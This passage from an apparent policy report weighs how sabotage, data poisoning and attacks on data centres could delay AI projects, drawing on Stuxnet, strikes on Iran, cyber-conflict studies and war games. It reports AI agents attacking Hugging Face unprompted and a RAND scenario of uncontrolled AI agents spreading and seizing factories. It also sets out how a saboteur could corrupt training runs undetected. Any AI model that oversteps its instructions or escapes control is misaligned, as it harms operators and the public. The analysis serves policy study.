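Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and go back to the latest one when something breaks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 chips that broke down and recovered 103 times. Training restarted after a median of 9.7 minutes, then typically took another 50 minutes to get back to 95 percent of full speed, so each breakdown delayed the run by roughly an hour. At that rate, a saboteur who crashed the run a hundred more times would delay it by about four days.

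Larger developers lose even less. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month run on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive work. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports several hardware interruptions an hour, but each delayed training by only tens of seconds because the system kept running on fewer chips while the faulty ones recovered. Otherwise, each delay would have been ten minutes or more. Failures were already routine in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3 run on about 16,000 chips had a hardware failure roughly every 2.8 hours.

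A saboteur might do better by corrupting the calculations without stopping them. Faulty chips sometimes cause such errors, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately introduced these errors far more often than they occur naturally while training small models on a single chip. Most of the errors left the model's performance close to normal, although they always changed its parameters somewhat. The harmful ones tended to leave visible signs, such as sudden spikes in the measurements that engineers watch. Repeating the latest training step was an effective remedy.

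Google uses a similar method. Its system immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares the results chip by chip, so it usually finds a faulty chip within minutes. In earlier runs, finding one could take many hours, and engineers then had to redo many steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. ByteDance has had more trouble finding faulty machines. Its engineers once needed over eight hours of testing to do so, and their standard diagnostic tool catches only 70 percent of such faults.

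Repeating a training step exposes a chip that gives different results for the same calculation, but it would not expose a poisoned document or a malicious change to the training code, because the system would calculate the same wrong result again. Other checks can catch some of these problems. Reflection compares new code with a trusted version, tests whether it affects the model's learning, and freezes the software before a long run. ByteDance changes its code much more often, and planned restarts for new code or data made up 17 percent of the incidents it recorded. An intruder there would therefore have many more chances to slip in a harmful change.

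Hendrycks and colleagues may therefore be right that engineers could mistake sabotage for bad luck, at least when the attacker alters code or data and the harm is small. But harm small enough to escape notice also delays the project less. The published studies don't establish how much an attacker could weaken a model before its developers noticed a problem.

### The cost of noticing late

If developers go back to a sound copy, as MIRI expects, the work they lose depends mostly on how long the corruption escaped notice. Suppose that an intruder corrupts a run on day 40, the engineers notice on day 55, and their last sound copy dates from day 39. They restart from that copy and lose 16 days. In general,

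days lost = day of detection − day of last sound copy + days spent on repairs.

The table assumes that repairs take no time.

| Day the engineers notice | Days lost |
|---|---|
| 41 | 2 |
| 47 | 8 |
| 55 | 16 |
| 90 | 51 |

Saving copies more often hardly helps here, because a copy from an hour before the corruption would have saved less than one of the 16 days. Frequent copies limit the damage from crashes, but hidden corruption has to be detected quickly.

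Developers also have to keep their old copies somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Storage space should not be an obstacle, since a full copy of Beam took up 7.7 terabytes during its first stage of training, and one a day for 90 days would need about 700 terabytes. Working out when the corruption began is harder. Engineers have to restart from a copy made before then, but the further back they go to be safe, the more good work they lose.

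In the worst case, a developer would lose every copy of a model's weights. Beam's main training stages took about 54 days in total: 21.9 days of initial training, about four days of intermediate training and four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. If the code and data survived, Reflection could repeat these stages in roughly two months. Leading companies may train for longer, but an attack that destroys only a model's weights cannot delay them by much more than the time it took to train the model. The developers would also keep what they learned the first time, which might make retraining faster.

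A saboteur whose attacks each set a project back 16 days would need twelve successful attacks to reach Delaney's six months. The finish date depends heavily on the interval between attacks. Suppose a run needs 90 days of sound work. If engineers discover such an attack every 60 days, they finish on day 122. If they discover one every 20 days, they gain only four days of progress each time and finish on day 442. If they discover one every 16 days, they never finish.

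Sabotage denies the rival its model, rather than delaying it, only in the last case. The attacker then has to ruin work as fast as the developers do it, regain access after every discovery, and stay hidden for 15 days each time, although the engineers now know that someone is attacking them. Cheap intrusion helps the attacker get back in but helps much less with staying hidden.

### Chips and their supply

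Training systems can replace a few broken machines quickly. Reflection used 16 of the 18 machines in each rack for its main job and kept the other two ready as spares. ByteDance calculated that a job on 1,024 machines needed four spares. The calculation assumes that machines fail independently, and Wan and colleagues say it is very rare for many to fail at once. Malicious code that disabled several hundred machines together would break that assumption, use up the spares and stop the run.

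If the chips still worked, engineers could clean the machines, test them and start again. Reflection tests every repaired machine for up to two and a half hours before using it, and a company can test many machines at once. Recovery would then probably take days, or longer if the engineers could not find the malicious code. If the attack had ruined the chips, the project would have to wait for new ones. None of these studies examines whether malicious code could permanently damage AI chips in large numbers.

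A state could also tamper with chips before delivery. Manufacturing defects already cause silent data corruption, so a few bad chips would look like ordinary faults, and developers would find and remove them as usual. A whole batch with the same hidden flaw would be a more serious problem, because engineers often find a faulty chip by comparing it with healthy ones.

Cutting off a rival's supply of new chips leaves its existing machines running but stops its computing capacity from growing. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a project that held the record and then received no new chips for a year would have less than a third of the new record. A long interruption could therefore do more to prevent a decisive lead than any of the attacks on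 a training run described above. But it would require export controls, a blockade or an attack on chip factories, and would work too slowly to stop an intelligence recursion already under way on existing chips.

### Power and cooling

An attack on the power supply can stop every chip in a data centre at once. Several power failures stopped Reflection's machines this way, and the company recovered. A blackout delays the project by the length of the outage plus the time to restart, so an attacker who wants a long delay has to break equipment that is hard to replace.

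In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported that the attacks damaged the buildings and their power equipment, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage. Eight weeks later, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put full recovery at nearly half a year. These centres provided general cloud services in a region at war, so an AI developer might repair a data centre in its home country faster. Amazon advised customers to move to other regions and restore their data from remote backups. An AI project with backups and enough chips elsewhere could do the same and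 resume long before the building was repaired.

Large transformers, which convert electricity between voltages, could take even longer to replace. Analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average wait in mid-2025 at 143 weeks for the type that connects power stations to the grid. The same firm estimated that imports would meet about 80 percent of American demand for power transformers that year. These waits are for new orders, and the owner of a damaged data centre might have a spare, buy a transformer from another project, or bring in generators. A government that considered the site vital could also move it to the front of the queue.

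Cooling failures are easy to spot. ByteDance's system detects an overheating chip within ten seconds, and chips slow down when they get too hot. An intruder would have to defeat these protections and know the site's equipment as well as Stuxnet's makers knew their target's to turn a cooling failure into lasting damage.

### One site or many

AI computing is concentrated in a few very large data centres, which helps a saboteur. The largest known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1,246 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts, and the five largest account for more than a quarter of that. The concentration is increasing. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI warns that its figures are often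 off by a factor of up to 1.4. Rebuilding a destroyed site of this size might take years, since the tracked sites that reach a gigawatt take between 1 and 3.6 years to do so from the start of construction.

But a project may not need any particular site, so disabling one may not stop it. In September, the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so more than half was elsewhere. A single training run may also use only part of a site. The initial training of Beam needed only about 1 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, counting each of Beam's chips, based on peak speed, as slightly more than two of the older H100 chips that Epoch AI uses as its unit. Runs at the leading companies are presumably much larger, so fewer sites could take them over.

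Google already trains across several data centres at once. Suppose a developer splits a run equally between four sites and an attack destroys one when 60 days of work remain. If the system adapts well, the other three can finish in 80 days, so spreading out the work limits the delay to 20 days.

Spreading a training run across several sites mainly protects it against missiles and power cuts. It offers much less protection against corruption, and could give hackers more places to get in. In a typical large run, all the machines repeatedly combine their results to update one shared model, so a single bad result can affect the whole model, whichever site it comes from. Google's system also coordinates all its chips from one program, which helps it recover quickly but would be a valuable target for an intruder.

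### A model its owner does not trust

Sabotage could also succeed by making a state afraid to use a working model. Delaney notes that China might plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then refuse to trust the model with sensitive military work, and without using AI for that work, it would struggle to turn a lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage.

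The poisoning experiment makes such a claim fairly plausible. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model learns from), whereas Beam trained on 23.8 trillion. If 250 documents were also enough to poison Beam, which the experiment did not test, its developers would be looking for about one token in 57 million. Even a careful search that found nothing might not reassure a general who was about to connect the model to weapons.

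The delay caused by distrust has no fixed length, because it lasts until the owner is confident again. Retraining from scratch takes weeks or months, and it removes the doubt only if the owner also trusts the data, the code and the people involved. A rival can revive the doubt with almost no effort by claiming sabotage again. But governments know that rivals have a strong incentive to lie about sabotage, and repeated claims without evidence would probably lose their effect.

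A government might keep a suspect model away from its weapons but still let it do AI research, where people can check the results by experiment, so an intelligence recursion would continue. A government that thought it was about to lose the race might use the model despite its doubts, which would increase the danger of losing control. Distrust therefore reduces the value of a finished model more effectively than it stops the project that produces it.

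### Days, months and years

The estimates below assume that the developer has sound backups, except where the table says otherwise.

| Damage | Likely delay | Can intrusion alone cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed run or temporary blackout | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Corruption that engineers notice late | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Loss of every copy, or poison throughout the data | Weeks to months | Yes, if the intruder reaches all the backups or poisons enough data |
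| Damaged building, power or cooling equipment | Months, less if the project can move | Possibly, for some equipment |
| Destroyed transformers with no substitute | Up to about four years | Possibly, but these studies do not test it |
| Destroyed gigawatt site | One to four years, less if the project can move | Very unlikely |
| No new chips | As long as the interruption lasts | Unlikely |

The longest delays come from physical destruction or lost supplies, which are hard to cause by hacking. A saboteur using only digital means could most plausibly delay a well-run project by days or weeks at a time. A six-month delay would probably require the saboteur to succeed many times against engineers looking for the sabotage, or to destroy every copy of a model that had taken at least six months to train. A shorter delay might be enough if the rival led by only a few weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues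 imagine a recursion that produces a decade of progress in a year. At that rate, a leader set back by 16 days would lose more than five months of progress at today's pace.

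## The record of state sabotage and cyber operations

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes for decades, and the results give some idea of how Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might work. Iran's nuclear programme is the longest case. Iran's enemies attacked it with a computer worm, explosions, a power cut and assassinations, and eventually bombed it.

### How Stuxnet worked

Stuxnet attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The centrifuges were an old design and often broke. Iran made replacements faster than the centrifuges failed, and it built a protection system that could isolate a failing centrifuge while the others kept running.

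*To kill a centrifuge*, by the industrial control system security specialist Ralph Langner, describes two versions of the worm. The earlier one existed by 2007 and took over the protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure keep rising, but they took care not to. Langner infers that they wanted the rotors to wear out early, because Iranian engineers would fairly easily have found the cause of a sudden mass failure.

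In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler version of the Stuxnet worm that changed the speed of the rotors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) explains that this version drove the motors towards 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, up from a normal frequency of about 1,064. A rotor that reached 1,410 hertz would probably fly apart. The worm then waited 27 days, slowed the motors for 50 minutes, waited another 27 days and started again. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm had to reach them on a removable drive, which an employee may have carried in unknowingly. A security company announced the discovery of the worm in July 2010, at least three years after the attackers wrote the first version.

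In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, just over a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also found 1,804 centrifuges, about a fifth of the total, disconnected in one part of the plant. eWeek reported that IAEA officials said up to a quarter were disabled. The two higher figures count centrifuges that were out of service, some of which may not have broken.

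Even the figure of 1,000 may overstate the worm's damage, because up to a tenth of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. Langner notes that outsiders don't know how many controllers the worm infected, and this uncertainty suited the attackers.

### What Stuxnet delayed and what it cost

Iran recovered quickly by some measures. A Western diplomat told CBS News that Iranian scientists had soon replaced the broken machines. According to Albright and colleagues, the plant produced enriched uranium significantly faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than before, and kept up that rate for months. But its output was far below what the centrifuges could in principle have achieved, and six groups of 164 centrifuges were still idle in August 2010.

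Estimates of the overall delay from Stuxnet differ widely. Slayton puts it at under three months. Some Obama administration officials believed it was 18 months to two years, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. Brookings' *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) says Stuxnet is widely credited with slowing Iran's progress towards a bomb. If six months is the delay that matters, as in Delaney's estimate for AI, Stuxnet achieved it only by the higher estimate, which came from officials whose government had helped carry out the attack.

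The estimates may differ partly because sabotage can set back one part of a programme and not another. Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had helped to slow the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The Iran Times also quoted its estimate that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had already installed about 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, leaving enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing another 1,000 would have used a fifth to a half of that reserve. Sabotaging hardware therefore does more harm to a state that cannot easily buy replacements, and the same could be true of an AI project cut off from the best chips.

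Slayton judges that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. The greatest expense was intelligence about the plant, followed by the work of hackers and nuclear engineers. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) cites an estimate of "hundreds of millions of dollars" and two or three years of development. Even at $200 million, the attackers would have paid $200,000 for each of 1,000 centrifuges. AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in software, but that would have cut only part of Stuxnet's cost.

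Stuxnet may be a poor guide to other attacks. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Brandon Valeriano calls it a likely outlier and notes that Natanz was an isolated target, hardened with rather cheap security measures. Langner expects that later attackers could do similar things without a state's resources, because Stuxnet's methods apply to other industrial equipment. He also thinks attackers could eventually turn the whole approach into algorithms. If AI can do that, the cost of physical sabotage could fall much further than Slayton's figures suggest, though someone would still have to learn how the target plant works.

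*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) disputes what Lindsay calls the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet favours weak states over strong ones, makes attack easier than defence, and undermines deterrence by hiding the attacker. Lindsay finds that Stuxnet supports the opposite conclusions. Two powerful states needed a great deal of expertise to gain a marginal advantage over a weaker one. He also argues that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact, because fear of a wider war gives states a reason to choose limited, secret attacks.

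Iranian hackers eventually disrupted the websites of American banks, affecting millions of customers. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* presents this as a reply to Stuxnet. It also describes Nitro Zeus, an American plan to bring Iran to a halt through cyberattacks if Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and drew the United States into a war. The preparations cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, a large expense even for the strongest cyber power.

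### From covert sabotage to bombing

Stuxnet was part of a much longer campaign. In July 2020, an explosion and fire at Natanz destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). In April 2021, a blackout hit the enrichment plant. Power is usually easy to restore, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually. In Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Albright said that a sudden stop would have destroyed some of them if the backup power had also failed. Computer chips have no moving parts, so a similar blackout would probably do less lasting harm to an AI project.

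Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Iran was also looking for leverage in talks with the United States, so the sabotage may not have been the only reason for the decision, but it clearly did not persuade Iran to hold back.

Israel and the United States later used force against Iran's nuclear programme. In October 2024, Israel destroyed a building at Parchin after signs that Iran had resumed research on high explosives, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Associated Press that an early American intelligence report suggested the bombing had set the programme back by only a few months. President Trump,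 however, said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" it.

American agencies later estimated a longer setback. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but two months of war did not change the estimate. The attacks mostly hit conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said Iran probably keeps its enriched uranium in deep underground sites that American bombs cannot reach.

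The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The day before the bombing began, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but have never seen it. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

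In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The attack therefore delayed Iraq but strengthened its wish for a weapon and made its work harder to detect.

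A state that was bombed for training a large model might move its research to smaller, hidden sites. This would slow the research if it needed very large data centres, but rivals would find it harder to tell when to attack again.

### How far the Iranian case resembles MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to what they call the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". For nearly two decades, states that feared a rival's technology kept finding ways to damage it and were willing to use force when milder methods did not stop it. This is close to how MAIM predicts saboteurs will behave, so the comparison supports that part of their case.

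The Iranian case gives much less support to the idea that the threat of sabotage deters states. Iran had good reason to expect sabotage after 2010 and still expanded its nuclear programme. In January 2013, it told the IAEA that it planned to install more than 3,000 centrifuges of a better design, according to NTI. Covert sabotage may have delayed the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites by some years, but it did not remove the reasons for it.

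Iran accepted the strictest limits on its nuclear program by agreement, in a 2015 deal with six powers. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and admitted more inspectors. The fear of attack may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but so did sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Iran's experience would give other states a reason to doubt the assurance that MAIM requires.

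Iran may have shown more restraint since June 2025. In October 2026, the head of the IAEA said the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). Iran may expect its enemies to bomb anything it rebuilds, which would be deterrence by denial. It may also lack the money, or be working somewhere inspectors cannot see. Any such restraint followed large-scale bombing, so it does not show that cyberattacks could have produced the same result.

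The most important difference is that Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States and Israel could bomb it, or threaten to, without risking nuclear retaliation. China and the United States could not do this to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missile strikes unnecessary between such powers, but covert sabotage did not make force unnecessary in Iran.

The targets also differ. Enriched uranium is compact and Iran could move it underground, whereas a gigawatt data centre is difficult to hide. But a state can easily hide other assets of an AI project. A copy of a model's weights fits on a small stack of disks, and researchers keep their knowledge when a building is destroyed. Albright told Ynet that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", referring to Israel's killing of leading Iranian nuclear scientists. Killing a nuclear-armed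 state's AI researchers would be a far graver step than hacking their computers.

North Korea is closer to MAIM in one respect, because it already had nuclear weapons. The United States tried to spoil its missile tests by attacking the systems that controlled and guided the missiles, according to *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen. The missile programme was one of North Korea's most important projects, but the attacks did not lead to escalation. They also did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017. This outcome matches the forecast of a commenter on Delaney's review, who expected mild sabotage to continue while both sides kept building.

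### Cyber conflict between rival states

Several studies have tested more systematically whether cyber operations escalate. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of states with an active rivalry, searching public records for cyber operations by one state against the other and rating their severity. They found cyber conflict in only 20 pairs, and most of it was mild. They concluded that states were showing restraint.

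A later version of the data covers 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. In their paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen found that cyberattacks rarely provoked cyberattacks in return and did not seem to deter them either. This is reassuring about the risk that every intrusion will start a spiral of retaliation. But operations too mild to provoke a response may also be too mild to make a rival change its plans.

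Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 acts of physical violence during the war in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), they report that the timing of one did not predict the timing of the other. Cyberattacks by one side did not lead to noticeably more or less fighting by the other, and hackers seemed to have trouble responding to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria gave similar results.

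This study is less informative about peacetime escalation, because the two sides in Ukraine were already shooting at each other. Many of the cyberattacks were also minor and may have been too weak to affect the fighting. The study is better evidence that ordinary hacking does little to coerce an enemy than that a damaging attack on a major power would be safe.

All these datasets depend on what becomes public. Valeriano argues that cyber breaches attract so much publicity that researchers can study them about as well as other kinds of conflict. This is probably truer of thefts and defaced websites than of sabotage that the victim mistakes for a fault. The datasets also omit attacks that governments considered and rejected. If leaders avoided the most dangerous attacks because they feared escalation, the record would make cyberattacks look safer than they are.

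### Why most cyber operations have been weak

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer attributes the limited effects of cyber operations to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one tends to worsen the other two. An attacker has to find a weakness in someone else's system and make the system do something its owner does not want, without the owner noticing too soon. Working quickly leaves less time to find ways of causing serious damage and makes mistakes more likely. More damaging attacks need more preparation and carry a greater risk of discovery or unintended effects.

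Maschmeyer tested the idea on five major Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after many months of preparation, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya did much more damage, estimated at ten billion dollars, and spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Maschmeyer found that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all five operations.

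Stuxnet fits the pattern fairly well. Its first version was very stealthy and carefully controlled, but slow. The later version was simpler and less stealthy, and it spread to computers far from Natanz, which led to its discovery.

An attack to sabotage an intelligence recursion would have to work within months or even weeks, cause a lasting delay, and avoid damaging hospitals or banks in a way that looks like the start of a war. AI could ease the trade-off between these requirements by speeding up the preparation, as AISI's Zero Energy tests suggest. But an attacker who takes over a network does not thereby learn which change would harm a training run most without being noticed. AI agents may also be harder to control than human hackers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

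Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, connects weak effects to low escalation. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), she and Shawn Lonergan give four reasons why a victim is unlikely to escalate:

- The victim may have no suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate.
- If it does have one, the effects are uncertain and often small.
- Using it may mean giving up access that is also valuable for spying.
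- The original attack has usually done too little harm to justify a military response.

The first three reasons also apply to a state that wants to coerce its rival. On this view, cyber operations are weak tools for both coercion and escalation, and cheaper intrusion would change little unless it also increased the damage. If AI made attacks much more damaging, they would become more useful for coercion, but the fourth reason would no longer hold, and there would be less reason to expect restraint in response. MAIM needs attacks strong enough to stop a project that a state may regard as essential to its future, and the record provides the least evidence about attacks of this kind.

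Lonergan (2025) discusses MAIM in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Like MIRI, she doubts that states can draw a clear red line for developing superintelligence or find a threat that outweighs the benefits of building it. She thinks threatening a particular use of AI in a particular crisis is more workable.

She bases this partly on experience with cyber operations. Great powers have largely failed to deter each other from developing and using malicious cyber tools, but they have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific situations. A red line at fully autonomous AI research falls between these cases, because it forbids a specific activity, but one that is hard to observe.

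Lonergan sees one way deterrence might work, in which a state threatens the energy supplies, data centres and access to advanced chips that AI development needs. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues propose. However, she warns that the companies developing AI may not share their governments' interests. She also expects autonomous AI weapons to weaken assurance if a rival doubts that their owner can call them off. An automated sabotage campaign could weaken assurance for the same reason.

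### Ambiguous intrusions and higher stakes

The record is less comforting if governments react to what they think an intrusion is for. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that states break into foreign networks for defensive as well as offensive reasons. The US National Security Agency, for example, broke into systems used by Chinese hackers to learn what they were planning. The victim cannot tell such an intrusion from preparation for an attack.

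When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, they reportedly disrupted its command and sensor networks just before the air strikes. After that, a government that found intruders in both its AI laboratories and its air defences during a crisis would have to consider that an attack might be coming. The most dangerous intrusions may therefore be those that have not yet done any harm, which a dataset is likely to record as minor or miss.

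An essay in War on the Rocks objects to the argument that operations such as Stuxnet had little blowback. People kept shopping and sharing photos online after Stuxnet, but this is very weak evidence of what governments feared or did in response. The essay urges scepticism about confident claims either way, because cause and effect are so hard to trace.

Most recorded cases also had much lower stakes than MAIM. None of these studies includes a cyberattack between nuclear powers in which either side thought its survival depended on the result. Valeriano suggests that states might escalate with cyber operations when the stakes are high enough, whether or not attack is easier than defence. His evidence of restraint is therefore a weak guide to how China or the United States would act if it expected the other to gain lasting dominance within months.

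Israel's campaign against Iran is the closest precedent for sabotage between AI powers, because Israeli leaders have long described an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence. Years of covert sabotage ended in open war. The cyberattacks probably did not cause the war, which arose from a dispute they had failed to settle. The main risk with AI may likewise be that a state fearing for its survival tries hacking first and turns to missiles if hacking fails. Cheaper hacking would then delay the use of force without making it unlikely, unless the delay gave the two sides time to reach an agreement.

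### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, making data centres a target in an actual war. Amazon divides each region into several "availability zones", separate data centres meant to back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Standard backup plans assume that zones fail one at a time, so many customers who had followed those plans still lost service.

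Iranian drones and missiles hit Amazon's data centers several times during the war, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Tech Newsday reported that at the end of April neither region could properly support customers' applications, and that Amazon had stopped billing those customers while it made repairs. An AI developer that spread its work over neighbouring sites could suffer a similar failure, because an enemy can attack all of them at once.

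Iranian state media said that Iran had struck the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud for an unclassified version of Claude, among other things, but did not say whether the strikes had affected it. The attack therefore had some connection to military AI, but these sites provided general cloud services, and there is no evidence that Iran wanted to slow the development of an American model.

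Iran already faced a large bombing campaign and had less to lose from escalation than a state at peace. The war had begun the day before the first strikes on data centres, so the American response to them cannot be separated from the rest of the fighting. The strikes show that a state at war will attack commercial data centres and can disable them for months. They provide little evidence of how Washington would respond to a peacetime strike on a data centre in the United States.

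### Has a state sabotaged a rival's AI project?

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a state deliberately sabotaging another state's AI project. The nearest incidents are distillation, which leaves the copied models intact, and the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the intruders were an American company's own agents rather than a state's.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence against MAIM. Its supporters expect the strongest attacks when a rival approaches a recursion, and METR found in October 2026 that recursive self-improvement had not yet begun at Anthropic. States may be waiting, or they may not see AI as a threat to their survival. The evidence against MAIM would be much stronger if a government could see and disrupt a rival's recursion but let it start anyway.

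Some sabotage may also have gone unrecognised. In 2007, somebody uploaded a copy of Stuxnet's first version to VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to check suspicious files. None of those companies understood what it was until years later, after the second version had been discovered and they knew what to look for.

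## War games and survey experiments on escalation

No case of AI sabotage between states has been confirmed, so researchers study how people respond to invented crises. In a war game or tabletop exercise, players act as leaders or advisers and make decisions as events unfold. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different versions of a story and compare their answers. Both methods can show how a belief or fact affects people's choices, which is hard to learn from real operations because governments keep their deliberations secret.

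### A rival's bid for AGI

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come close to the situation that MAIM describes. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who often act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future and has two turns. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these exercises, and its reports on two of the scenarios cover ten runs.

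*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. The United States therefore starts as a rival watching China's project and then becomes the country in the lead.

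The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected it to give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first recommended more aggressive action that would require the government to cut short its usual procedures. They also more seriously considered options that would help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

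This supports one part of the argument for MAIM, that a government's belief in a decisive advantage would make it more willing to act against a rival. But RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, and players who already favoured a hard line towards China may have been quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. "Countering" China's progress can also mean many things short of sabotage. Players often recommended speeding up their own side's project through more investment and looser energy regulations.

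In Intelligence Rising, a board game about an AI race, four teams typically play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. These players act as saboteurs would under MAIM. But the leaders in those games had not held back, so any threat they faced had not deterred them.

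The developers also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. A MIRI author similarly said that in the tabletop games he had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. These observations agree with the engineering evidence but add little to it, because the designers' rules or a facilitator's judgement determine how much damage an attack does. The results therefore partly reflect what those people already believed.

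### When nobody knows who attacked

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario starts with a cyberattack that nobody can attribute. It hits robots, drones, driverless cars, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the scenario, players learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

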